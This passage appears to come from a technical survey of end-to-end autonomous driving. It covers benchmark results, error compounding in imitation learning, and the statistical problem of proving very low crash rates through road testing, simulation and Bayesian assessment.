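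Most driving is easy to extrapolate, which is a harder problem to correct. AD-MLP, a small network without camera input, plans only from the car's motion and past path. On the full set of recordings, it had an average error of 0.56 m and a collision rate of 0.20%, compared with PARA-Drive's 0.56 m and 0.17%. In 686 moments with a turn or lane change, AD-MLP's collision rate rose to 0.94%, while PARA-Drive's was 0.14%. It is plausible that a planner without camera input would do worse in these moments. But 0.14% of 686 is about one case, so this subset is too small to rank the better systems reliably.

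*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open Loop End to End* (2024) reported that open-loop testing on nuScenes was nevertheless common practice. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that nobody had yet demonstrated UniAD in closed loop.

*Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results from both kinds of test for its system, VeteranAD. The system starts with 20 typical paths. For each path, it collects features from the camera images, the bird's-eye view and nearby road users around the next point, uses them to adjust that point, and then moves on to the following one. Perception therefore concentrates on places where the car might go.

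On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings, VeteranAD scored 90.2 out of 100, compared with 84.0 for PARA-Drive and 83.4 for UniAD. The VeteranAD paper calls these closed-loop metrics, but NAVSIM is non-reactive, meaning other road users do not respond to the car. Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, is a true closed-loop test.

| System | Open loop: average path error | Closed loop: driving score | Closed loop: successful routes |
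|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 3.64 m | 18.1 | 0% |
| TCP-traj | 1.70 m | 59.9 | 30.0% |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 42.4 | 15.0% |
| UniAD-Base | 0.73 m | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| DriveTransformer | 0.62 m | 63.5 | 35.0% |
| VeteranAD | 0.60 m | 64.2 | 33.9% |

TCP-traj had almost twice the open-loop path error of VAD but completed twice as many routes. It had a training advantage because it learned to copy the internal features of an expert driving program. Even so, the comparison shows that a small open-loop error is a poor predictor of successful driving. The success rates of VeteranAD and DriveTransformer are too close to rank the two systems, since chance alone gives each rate a standard error of about three percentage points over 220 routes.

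VeteranAD completed about twice as many routes as UniAD but still failed on two out of three. These research systems fail far too often to test whether joint training can reach one failure in 10,000 hours, but the results show that joint training can improve a driving system trained on the same data.

### Driving by inertia

AD-MLP's good scores suggest a shortcut that networks with cameras can learn too. In most recordings, a car travelling at 30 m/s is still going about that fast a second later, so a network can reduce its training error considerably by continuing the car's past motion and giving little weight to the scene. In the example of the stopped car, a network that did this would drive into it.

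Tang, Feng and colleagues call this driving by inertia in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (AAAI 2026). They show a scene in which VAD, a jointly trained system, plans a path into a stopped vehicle. To measure how much each system depends on the car's own speed, they fed false speeds to VAD and to their own system, AdaptiveAD. One branch of AdaptiveAD plans from perception features that exclude the car's motion, another uses the motion, and a third part combines the results.

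| Speed given to the network | VAD: path error | VAD: successful routes | AdaptiveAD: path error | AdaptiveAD: successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 16.9% | 0.47 m | 19.2% |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 13.2% | 2.41 m | 16.4% |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 3.22 m | 7.3% | 2.74 m | 9.5% |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 3.5% | 4.08 m | 5.8% |

The path errors come from nuScenes in open loop and the successful routes from Bench2Drive in closed loop.

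Tang and colleagues conclude that their design, AdaptiveAD, greatly reduces the dependence on speed. The open-loop results support this less than they appear to. With the speed set to zero, VAD's error grew by a factor of 9 and AdaptiveAD's by a factor of 8.7. AdaptiveAD's advantage is clearer in closed loop, where it kept 30% of its successful routes and VAD kept only 20%.

A large error when the test supplies a false speed also doesn't prove that a network neglects the scene, because any planner needs the car's speed. A modular planner would plan badly too if it calculated a speed of zero while the car was moving. A more direct test would keep the speed correct and add a stopped car to the road, as the example does for a single scene.

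### When one mistake leads to the next

Joint training reduces errors that pass from stage to stage within a cycle, but errors can also build up from one cycle to the next. Most of these networks learn to imitate recordings of good drivers, who seldom drift half out of their lane. After a small steering mistake, the next camera image may show a situation that is rare in the training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

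Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound for this effect. Let ε be the probability that the learned driver chooses a wrong action in the situations that the expert encounters, and T the number of steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is as bad as possible, then

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ T² × ε

The square comes from the worst case. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, and all the remaining steps, up to T of them, may then go wrong.

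With ε = 10⁻⁶ and T = 1,000, or 100 seconds at ten cycles a second, the bound is

1,000² × 10⁻⁶ = 1

If each mistake caused only one bad step, the expected number of extra bad steps would be 1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.001, a thousandth of the bound for the same error rate on recorded data. The bound is reasonably tight in the worst case. The chance of any mistake in 1,000 steps is about 0.1%, and a mistake at a random moment leaves 500 steps on average, which gives an expected 0.5 extra bad steps.

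Corrective data can bring the growth close to linear. In a method called DAgger, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), the learned driver steers, and an expert states the right action for each situation that results. Engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the process. The paper tested it on steering a car in a racing game. If recovering from a mistake costs at most u bad steps, the extra cost is roughly

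u × T × ε

If recovery takes two seconds (u = 20), this formula gives 0.02 for the same numbers. But ε here is the error rate in situations that the learned driver itself reaches, which may be much higher than 10⁻⁶ until the network has learned from the corrections. Corrections are also harder to collect on the road than in a game, because a test car can't safely explore every mistake and people find it difficult to judge the right steering angle without holding the wheel.

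For a car, the Speed of recovery therefore matters most. At 36,000 cycles an hour, an error rate of 10⁻⁶ means a mistake about every 28 hours. A car that returns to the middle of its lane within a second can easily tolerate this, but if every mistake caused a crash, the MTBF would be about 28 hours.

### Steering has no exact right answer

Ross and Bagnell's calculation treats each action as right or wrong, which suits a choice such as "change lanes" or "stay". But a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a network will almost never match the expert's exactly. It makes a tiny error in almost every cycle, rather than a serious error in one cycle in a million.

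Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these tiny errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A deviation of a thousandth of a millimetre that grows by 1% per cycle reaches about 2 cm after 1,000 cycles. At 2% per cycle it would reach about 400 m, so the car would have left the road long before then. If deviations instead shrink by 10% per cycle, the total deviation stays at or below ten times the size of a single error, even if a new error of the same size occurs in every cycle.

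Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. They construct two systems that a learner can't distinguish using only the expert's recordings. Each needs a different response, and the right response for one makes the other unstable. A learner that imitates the expert closely must therefore get one of them wrong. This applies to any training method that uses only the expert's recordings, as long as the resulting driver responds smoothly to its inputs and has at most simple random variation.

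There are several ways out:

- The expert's recordings can cover a sufficiently wide spread of situations, including small deviations and their corrections.
- The driver can use a diffusion policy, which draws its actions from a more complex probability distribution.
- The driver can use action chunking, which means carrying out a short series of planned actions before reacting again.

In a simulation of a deliberately difficult system, errors grew severely under ordinary imitation. A diffusion policy did better, and grouping its actions into chunks of four or eight improved it further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and wider data collection as remedies for this error growth.

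Chunking is risky in traffic because the car does not respond to new images while it carries out a chunk of actions. At ten cycles a second, eight actions take 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 24 m. It is safer for the network to plan a path and for a conventional controller to correct deviations from it in every cycle.

The theorem describes a worst case and assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. Engineers know well how a car responds to steering, so they can build a controller that makes deviations shrink. They know much less about how other drivers respond when the car hesitates or edges forward, so errors in dealing with traffic are more likely to compound than errors in keeping to a lane.

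### Does joint training need more data?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argued that an end-to-end system can need exponentially more examples than one built from parts. They first consider how many examples are needed to test a system. A system that fails on a share 2ε of examples has its first failure after 1/(2ε) examples on average, and a test with far fewer can't distinguish it from a system that fails half as often. Showing that a system's failure rate is below ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples.

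A system with separate parts offers a shortcut. Hitting another vehicle requires that the vehicle is in a dangerous position and that the detector misses it:

P(failure) = P(dangerous position) × P(miss | dangerous position)

If the detector misses dangerous vehicles no more often than others, the second factor is at most P(miss), which engineers can measure on all vehicles. The same reasoning extends to several detectors. If a failure requires three events with a probability of 10⁻⁶ each, and each is at most 1.1 times as likely when the others have happened, its probability is about

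1.1³ × (10⁻⁶)³ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸

By the paper's formula, about 16 million examples without any of the three events would be enough to support this at 95% confidence, whereas a direct test would need on the order of 10¹⁸ examples.

The near-independence assumption also weakens Mobileye's case for redundant channels. The claim about dangerous vehicles is plausible for ordinary ones, since a car directly ahead is close and easy to detect. It is less plausible for an overturned lorry across the lane, which is both dangerous and unlike most of the training data.

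The argument also has a gap that independent detectors wouldn't close. The bound for the whole car includes the probability of a failure when every part has worked. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that this probability is close to zero and give a bursting tyre as an example. But it also covers situations that engineers built no part to handle, such as a pedestrian trapped under the car. Showing that it is below ε still takes about 1/ε examples, so the shortcut doesn't avoid the large test.

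The proof is about testing, too. The paper's only claim about training is that an end-to-end system is likely to need several orders of magnitude more examples to train than to test.

Newer theory on training finds a much smaller disadvantage. It studies chains in which a computer applies the same learned step T times, as language models do when they reason. According to *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), the number of examples doesn't depend on T if the examples include all the intermediate results. If they include only the final answer, the number grows at most in proportion to T. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) gives the matching worst case, in which the learner needs at least on the order of

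(d × T + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, where d measures how complex the step is and δ is the permitted chance that training fails. For a chain of four stages, that would be a factor of about four.

End-to-end learning can even be easier than learning the individual step. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which the single step is hard to learn, but the final answer is always the same, so learning it requires no examples. In a milder version from driving, a car that has to brake for both bicycles and pedestrians can learn to brake without learning to distinguish them.

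These results don't transfer directly to driving systems, whose stages differ from one another. They also assume that some network in the chosen class makes no errors. Having enough examples doesn't guarantee that a computer can find that network in a reasonable time. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* cites a proof that learning from final answers alone can be computationally hard even when learning each step is easy.

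The evidence favors training the chain jointly while keeping the intermediate labels. UniAD and PARA-Drive both do this, and both performed worse without the labels. The 2016 paper was right that these labels are valuable, but they can be used in end-to-end training.

### Parts that engineers can still measure

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a car is safe enough for its purpose. Joint training makes it harder to base a safety case on separate tests of each stage. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that it may be unclear which component is responsible when a unified network performs well, and that the cause of a failure can be harder to find than in a modular system.

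The survey proposes training the network end to end while keeping explicit outputs, such as lanes, occupied areas, candidate paths and estimates of uncertainty. These outputs help engineers investigate a crash and let a separate program compare the planned path with the detected objects and brake if the two conflict.

They are weaker evidence than a modular car's object list because planning may not depend on them. PARA-Drive computes the object list and the planned path from the same shared features, but uses neither to compute the other. The list may therefore contain the stopped car while the path runs straight through it. Conversely, UniAD has planned reasonable paths around objects it didn't detect. This means engineers can't convert the list's miss rate into a collision rate the way Oboril and colleagues did for a modular car. They also can't test planning on hand-labelled objects if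 it doesn't accept a list as input.

A checker that uses the list can catch the first kind of error, in which the object is listed but the path is wrong. Like any checker that shares the main system's perception, it can't catch a path into an object that perception missed.

Joint training also makes updates harder. In a modular car, engineers can replace the planner without changing the measured miss rate of perception. Retraining a joint network can change every stage, so the earlier measurements no longer apply. Engineers can freeze the perception part and retrain the rest, but they lose some of the benefit of joint training.

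### What the companies describe

Waymo, Tesla, Wayve and Nvidia all describe end-to-end training, but they add different things to it. In a December 2025 post on its approach to safe AI, Waymo describes a large model that it can train end to end and whose parts exchange learned features. The model also outputs explicit representations of objects and road layout, and a separate layer in the car checks the planned path.

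In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, described a single network that turns camera images and other inputs into driving commands. The network can also output intermediate results, such as a 3D map of occupied space, to help engineers understand its decisions. Wayve also presents its AI Driver as an end-to-end system, and says it doesn't depend on detailed maps.

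In January 2026, Nvidia announced a driver-assistance system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in which an end-to-end network does the main driving while a conventional software stack runs in parallel as a safety check.

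## How can so low a failure rate be demonstrated?

The most direct way to show that a car rarely fails is to drive it for a long time and count the failures. If the failure rate is a constant λ, the chance of driving T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Suppose a regulator wants evidence that the rate is below a limit L. A car whose rate is exactly L has only a 5% chance of a clean record if T is long enough that

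e^(−L × T) = 0.05, which gives T = ln(20)/L ≈ 3/L

This is the zero-failure rule. To claim a rate below L with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3/L hours without a failure.

| Claimed limit, per hour | Failure-free hours | Miles at 30 mph | Time for 100 cars driving non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ (human drivers, police-reported crashes) | 30,000 | 900,000 | 12 days |
| 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ (US deaths, 2025) | 9 million | 270 million | 10 years |
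| 10⁻⁷ (EU indicative criterion) | 30 million | 900 million | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (aviation analogy) | 3 billion | 90 billion | 3,400 years |

The 95% confidence level means that a car whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in 20. It does not mean that this particular car has a 95% probability of being good enough.

A car that meets the limit can easily fail such a test. A car with a third of the permitted failure rate has a 37% chance of finishing without a failure, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate still fails about one test in four. If the tester decides in advance to allow one failure, the test must last 4.7/L hours. Allowing two requires 6.3/L hours.

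The rule also assumes that the test hours resemble later use and that failures are independent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a company could collect easy miles on empty roads. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption of independence and finds that more testing is needed after consecutive failures than after the same number of scattered ones.

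### RAND's billions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known mileage figures. It uses 2013 accident rates to calculate how far autonomous cars would have to drive before their safety could be compared with that of US drivers.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
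|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A car 20% better than people really is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Recalculating the table gives the same results. The first row applies the zero-failure rule. The second follows from the random error in a count of x deaths, which is about √x. Reducing the relative margin of error at 95% confidence, 1.96/√x, to 0.2 requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' fatality rate.

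The last row includes a requirement that the test have an 80% chance of detecting that the car is better. Without this requirement, 5 billion miles would be enough, but half of all such tests would miss the improvement. For a car only 5% better than human drivers, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes billions of miles only when the difference is small. If a test allows at most one death in 435 million miles, a car ten times safer than human drivers would pass 92% of the time, and a car no safer than them would pass only 5% of the time. The required distance also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to 64 million.

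A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Shashua's hypothetical fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving five hours a day at 30 mph, would cover 15 million miles a day and reach that total in two years. But those cars would be carrying passengers the whole time, so the evidence would be complete only long after the decision to deploy. For crashes of all severities combined, a small fleet can drive enough miles before it carries passengers.

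### Why 1/p hours are too few

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar argument with a lemma. If a system has an accident with probability p in each sample, and engineers draw 1/p samples, the chance that they see no accident is at least e⁻², or 13.5%, and is close to e⁻¹, or 37%, for small p. No test based on those samples can reliably distinguish the system from one that never has accidents, because the two often produce identical records.

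The paper converts this into 30 million miles for a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and 30 billion miles for 10⁻⁹, and describes these distances as enough evidence, but they are too short by its own lemma. Driving 1/p hours without a failure gives 63% confidence, and 95% confidence requires three times the distance, or 90 billion miles for 10⁻⁹.

Aviation engineers had met the same obstacle by 1993, when Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that the reliability of life-critical software could not be measured by testing, because confirming the required failure rates would take far too long. They added that using redundant versions of the software would not solve the problem, since engineers would have to test just as long to show that the versions failed independently.

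Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a clean record predicts. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about λ, treats all values as equally likely, and then sees t hours without a failure. The chance of another h hours without one is

P(no failure in the next h hours) = t/(t + h)

After a million hours without a failure, the chance of another million without one is only 50%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) recalls that earlier researchers called such requirements "ultra-high reliability". Strong confidence that a car meets them must come partly from evidence other than observed driving, such as the car's design or the checks made during development.

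### What prior evidence buys

Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, specified before the test. Few engineers could justify one, and when no failures occur, the result depends heavily on the distribution's shape. Zhao and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable distribution consistent with those statements.

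In their main example, an assessor has confidence θ that the car meets its engineering goal, a fatality rate of at most ε per mile. The claim to be proved is weaker, namely that the rate is below L. In the least favourable case, the car either only just meets the goal or lies just above L. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−Ln)]

Setting this to 95% gives

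n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (L − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set L to the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and ε to a hundredth of that. They publish the results for 10% and 90%, and results for other percentages can be calculated from the formula.

| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
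| 95% | None |

Someone who is 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than people therefore needs a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. An assessor who thinks the odds are even needs almost the same number of miles as RAND's figure. The assessor in the last row was already 95% sure, so the case rests entirely on the prior evidence.

For the strictest target, the same 90% confidence in a goal a hundred times lower would reduce the required testing from 90 billion miles to about 23 billion, which is still impractical. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise presents the method as a way to make testing feasible for people who are already fairly confident in the car.

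It is hard to say where the 90% would come from. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety monitor without machine learning, so that engineers can verify it thoroughly and look up how often similar verified systems later proved faulty. This is reasonable for a monitor with its own sensors, but not for one that shares the main system's object list.

A single death can also add more miles to the required distance than the prior evidence removed. Under the least favourable distribution, a car that meets the goal is now almost perfect, with a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, so a death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it. By the same method, the distance needed for the human-level claim rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million for the zero-failure approach extended to one death.

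The records must also be detailed enough to distinguish types of error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a planned path or intervenes. In their example, the monitor intervened needlessly twice and missed two dangers in 50,000 decisions. A log that recorded only the total of four errors would not show how many were dangerous. They found that assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

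### After a software update

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of planning code resets the mileage count to zero, because the change may introduce a failure that the old version didn't have. Companies update their software frequently, so this argument, taken literally, would make every mileage record useless within weeks.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old version's driving record can still count as evidence for the new version. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has confidence φ that the new version is at least as safe.

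| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With a doubt of 1%, the demonstration requires 19 million miles of driving. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day at 30 mph would need about two months to cover that distance, so a company that released an update every month would always release the next version before completing the miles for the current one.

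In the last row, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, despite all the earlier driving. This is because the assessor had strong evidence that the old version met its goal but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. If the company repeats the design checks on the new version, it can assess that version from scratch and need fewer miles.

The φ that engineers can justify depends on what they changed. If they correct one rule in a conventional planner, they can search for every situation in which the old and new versions act differently. If they retrain a joint network, any output may have changed, and they would need strong evidence to be 99% confident that nothing got worse.

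A similar problem arises when the software stays the same but the conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven through the winter and continues into the summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. They set out to demonstrate a limit of one failure in 1,000 scenarios, which is far easier than any target for deaths. They leave software updates to future work.

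### Making rare crashes common

Simulation is cheaper than driving, but ordinary random simulation also needs a very large number of runs to measure rare events. With N runs and a crash probability p per run, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(N × p). For a crash that happens once in a million runs, a relative error of 1% takes 10 billion runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of 10,000 trips, and crashes happen only on those trips. The engineers make it brake hard in half of the simulations, which is 5,000 times too often, so they count each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. If 20 of 1,000 simulations end in a crash, the estimate is

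20/1,000 × 1/5,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per trip

Ordinary simulation would need about five million runs to produce 20 crashes. In general, each crash x gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is its probability in real traffic and q its probability in the simulation:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that crash

The correction is exact if p, the assumed frequency of hard braking, is right. If the engineers set p at 1 trip in 10,000 but hard braking happens on 1 in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, no matter how many simulations they run.

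### OpenPilot in the simulator

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) tested a complete driving system with a related method called multilevel splitting. The method runs a batch of random simulations, ranks them by how close they came to a collision, and replaces the safest with altered copies of the more dangerous ones. It repeats this until the remaining runs are failures. If each of four rounds keeps the most dangerous tenth, the final runs represent events with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

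Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma AI, by connecting its camera networks and planner to the CARLA simulator. In each run, six cars drove on a motorway for up to ten seconds, with random weather and starting speeds. The other cars followed a model of human driving that earlier researchers had checked against motorway recordings. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

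About one run in 10,000 failed. At 20 m/s, a ten-second run covers 200 m, so that rate equals one failure in about 1,250 miles, or 28 hours, of driving.

Splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of ordinary runs. Norden and colleagues then trained a network to generate scenes similar to the failures. With both steps, they needed about a hundredth as many runs as ordinary simulation. They treated an estimate from 160,000 ordinary runs as the true value, but those runs would contain only about 16 failures, so that estimate is uncertain by about 25%.

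Most failures happened in heavy rain or with the sun shining into the camera. One crash that at first looked like a perception failure came from how the planner used perception's output. That output correctly showed that the position of the car ahead had become very uncertain. The planner used the average of the possible positions, which had shifted forward, and accelerated into the car. Each stage worked roughly as its designers intended, so tests of either stage alone would not have found this failure. This is a good reason to test the whole chain.

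The figure of 1,250 miles applies to OpenPilot in simulation, not on the road. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, and no driver who could step in. The networks also received computer-generated images.

Estimating the rate of much rarer failures would not take much more computing. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per ten-second run, over 300,000 times rarer than the failures in this study. In theory, the variance of splitting grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so two to three times as many runs would give the same accuracy. The difficulty would be making the traffic model accurate for events that rare.

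### An estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵

Engineers can avoid artificial images by simulating the perception system's errors instead of its input. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) trained the YOLOv3 detector on real traffic images from KITTI. They then trained a small network to predict how likely the detector was to find an object, given the object's type, position, orientation and visibility. This perception error model replaced the detector in the simulator.

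Their test car followed another at 70 km/h with a gap of 15 m until the car in front stopped abruptly. None of 10,000 ordinary simulations ended in a crash. Over ten rounds of 100 runs, the computer then learned at which distances missed detections lead to crashes. It left the detection probability almost unchanged at safe distances and lowered it as the cars got closer. In the final round, 52 of 100 runs ended in a crash, and reweighting the runs gave a crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

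A simulation can produce many crashes and still badly underestimate the failure rate. When Innes and Ramamoorthy made the detector miss the car half the time, 77 of 100 runs crashed, but the estimated failure probability was 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Those runs were full of misses that weren't needed to cause a crash and that the real detector would almost never have made, so their weights in the estimate were close to zero. The runs didn't include the few crashes that would have dominated a correct estimate.

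Even the better estimate is probably far too low for a real car. The error model treats the misses in successive images as independent once it knows the object's type, position and visibility. Innes and Ramamoorthy illustrate the rarity of crashes with a detector that misses 1% of objects and must fail in 20 images in a row, which gives 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. But misses tend to come in runs, and if each has a 90% chance of continuing into the next image, the probability is

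0.01 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.0014

Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model leaves out weather, time of day and ghost detections, and that the method depends on a well-calibrated error model. A company could add weather and how long past misses lasted to the model, but would need recordings of many long misses.

### Trained opponents

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to teach the simulated drivers around a test vehicle when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Ordinary reinforcement learning works badly here because the software learns nothing from the harmless moments that make up almost all driving. Their "dense" version removes those moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together.

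The simulated drivers behave normally most of the time, and reweighting corrects for their extra aggression. The team also tested a real automated car on test tracks, where it reacted to simulated vehicles. They reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2026) later presented a method for assessing the behavior of automated cars before companies deploy them in large numbers.

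This work still depends on a model of how often drivers cut in or brake hard. Recordings can supply these frequencies for common manoeuvres, but contain few examples of the rarest ones.

### A simulator that is right for only one planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise the most serious objection to all these methods, which is that a simulator validated with one planner may be wrong about another. Suppose engineers have confirmed that a simulator predicts a planner's accident rate to within 10⁻⁹. They then install a new planner which, with a probability of 10⁻⁸, confuses human drivers with odd behavior and causes an accident. Because the old planner never behaved this way, the simulator may not model how people react to it. It would then predict no accidents from this cause, although the true rate is ten times the permitted error. The engineers would have to validate the simulator again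 for every new planner, which Mobileye considers as hard as validating the planner itself.

The argument correctly shows that a simulator can be wrong about a new planner, but not how often this happens. Even in Mobileye's example, the simulator can reproduce the odd manoeuvre, since the planner's own software produces it, and only the human reaction is missing. Engineers can search the simulations for actions that the old planner never took and try those on a test track or with a safety driver. This works for a sudden stop on an empty road, but less well for a slight hesitation that looks harmless to an engineer and misleads the driver behind.

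Simulated comparisons between versions are also more reliable than simulated estimates of absolute crash rates. If the simulated human drivers are all a little too attentive, the simulator underestimates crashes for both versions, and part of the error cancels when engineers compare them. Norden and colleagues regard road testing as the standard of proof and want it to confirm simulation results. This gives simulation a more modest role than replacing billions of miles of road testing.

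Some developers use a fixed list of test scenarios instead of a traffic model. Mobileye objects that engineers may tune the car to pass the list. Testers also can't convert a pass rate into failures per hour unless they know how often each scenario occurs.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more frequent than crashes, so researchers have tried to estimate one from the other. Extreme value theory provides the mathematics. It states that, under fairly general conditions, values far above a high threshold u follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

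P(exceeding u by more than y | above u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

As an invented example, suppose a car needs to brake harder than 5 m/s² once every 100 hours, and collides if it needs to brake harder than 10 m/s². With σ = 0.5 m/s², the prediction depends on ξ as follows.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss becomes a collision | Hours per collision |
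|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | Never |
| 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 million |
| 0.1 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 |

After 10,000 hours, the car has had about 100 near misses, and the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. That is too imprecise to tell a car that crashes every 100,000 hours from one that never crashes. A hundred times as much driving would reduce the error to 0.01, making the estimate useful.

More data doesn't help estimate the rate of collisions that have no near misses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that the relation between near misses and accidents holds in the rare, difficult cases. If perception never detects a stopped lorry, the car doesn't brake at all, and its record shows no problem until the impact. Extrapolation works best when the danger builds up gradually, as it does when a car follows too closely, and when independent sensors measure the near misses.

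Disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software, have the same weakness and also depend on how nervous the driver is. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable for safety claims.

### Scenarios nobody has seen

A car may also meet a situation that no engineer has recorded or simulated. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how often this will happen. If many types have appeared exactly once, many others have probably not appeared yet. The rate of new types is approximately

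types seen exactly once / hours of driving

Suppose a fleet has driven a million hours, and its engineers have sorted all unusual events into types, 50 of which occurred only once. The fleet can expect an event of a new type about every 20,000 hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The death rate from these new events alone will stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour only if fewer than 1 in 500 of them is fatal.

The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the types. If "animal on the road" is one type, a kangaroo does not count as new, but it may still confuse a detector trained on deer. The estimate also does not show how dangerous the new types will be. It is most useful for tracking one fleet over time with fixed categories, because a rate that stops falling suggests that many rare situations have yet to appear.

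### Deploying before the proof is complete

No method can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ before deployment, so some safety researchers want to make deployment part of the demonstration. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) would accept less statistical confidence at the start if the company has tested as much as practicable, follows sound engineering practice and commits to strict monitoring afterwards.

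Peter Bishop and colleagues call a gradual version of this "confidence bootstrapping". As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the operator expands in stages, and each failure-free stage justifies a larger one. Conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower bound on the chance of getting through the next stage without a failure.

The formula from 1993 gives a rough limit on how fast an operator can expand. For a 95% chance of no failures in the next stage, that stage can be at most a nineteenth as long as all the driving so far. An operator with a million failure-free hours could add about 53,000, then slightly more in the following stage. With no other evidence, its chance of reaching 30 million hours without a failure would be only 1 in 30, even though each stage had a 95% chance of passing without one. Gradual expansion therefore limits how many people a bad version can harm, provided that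 the operator stops expanding when a failure occurs.

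## How close are deployed fleets, and how fast do they improve?

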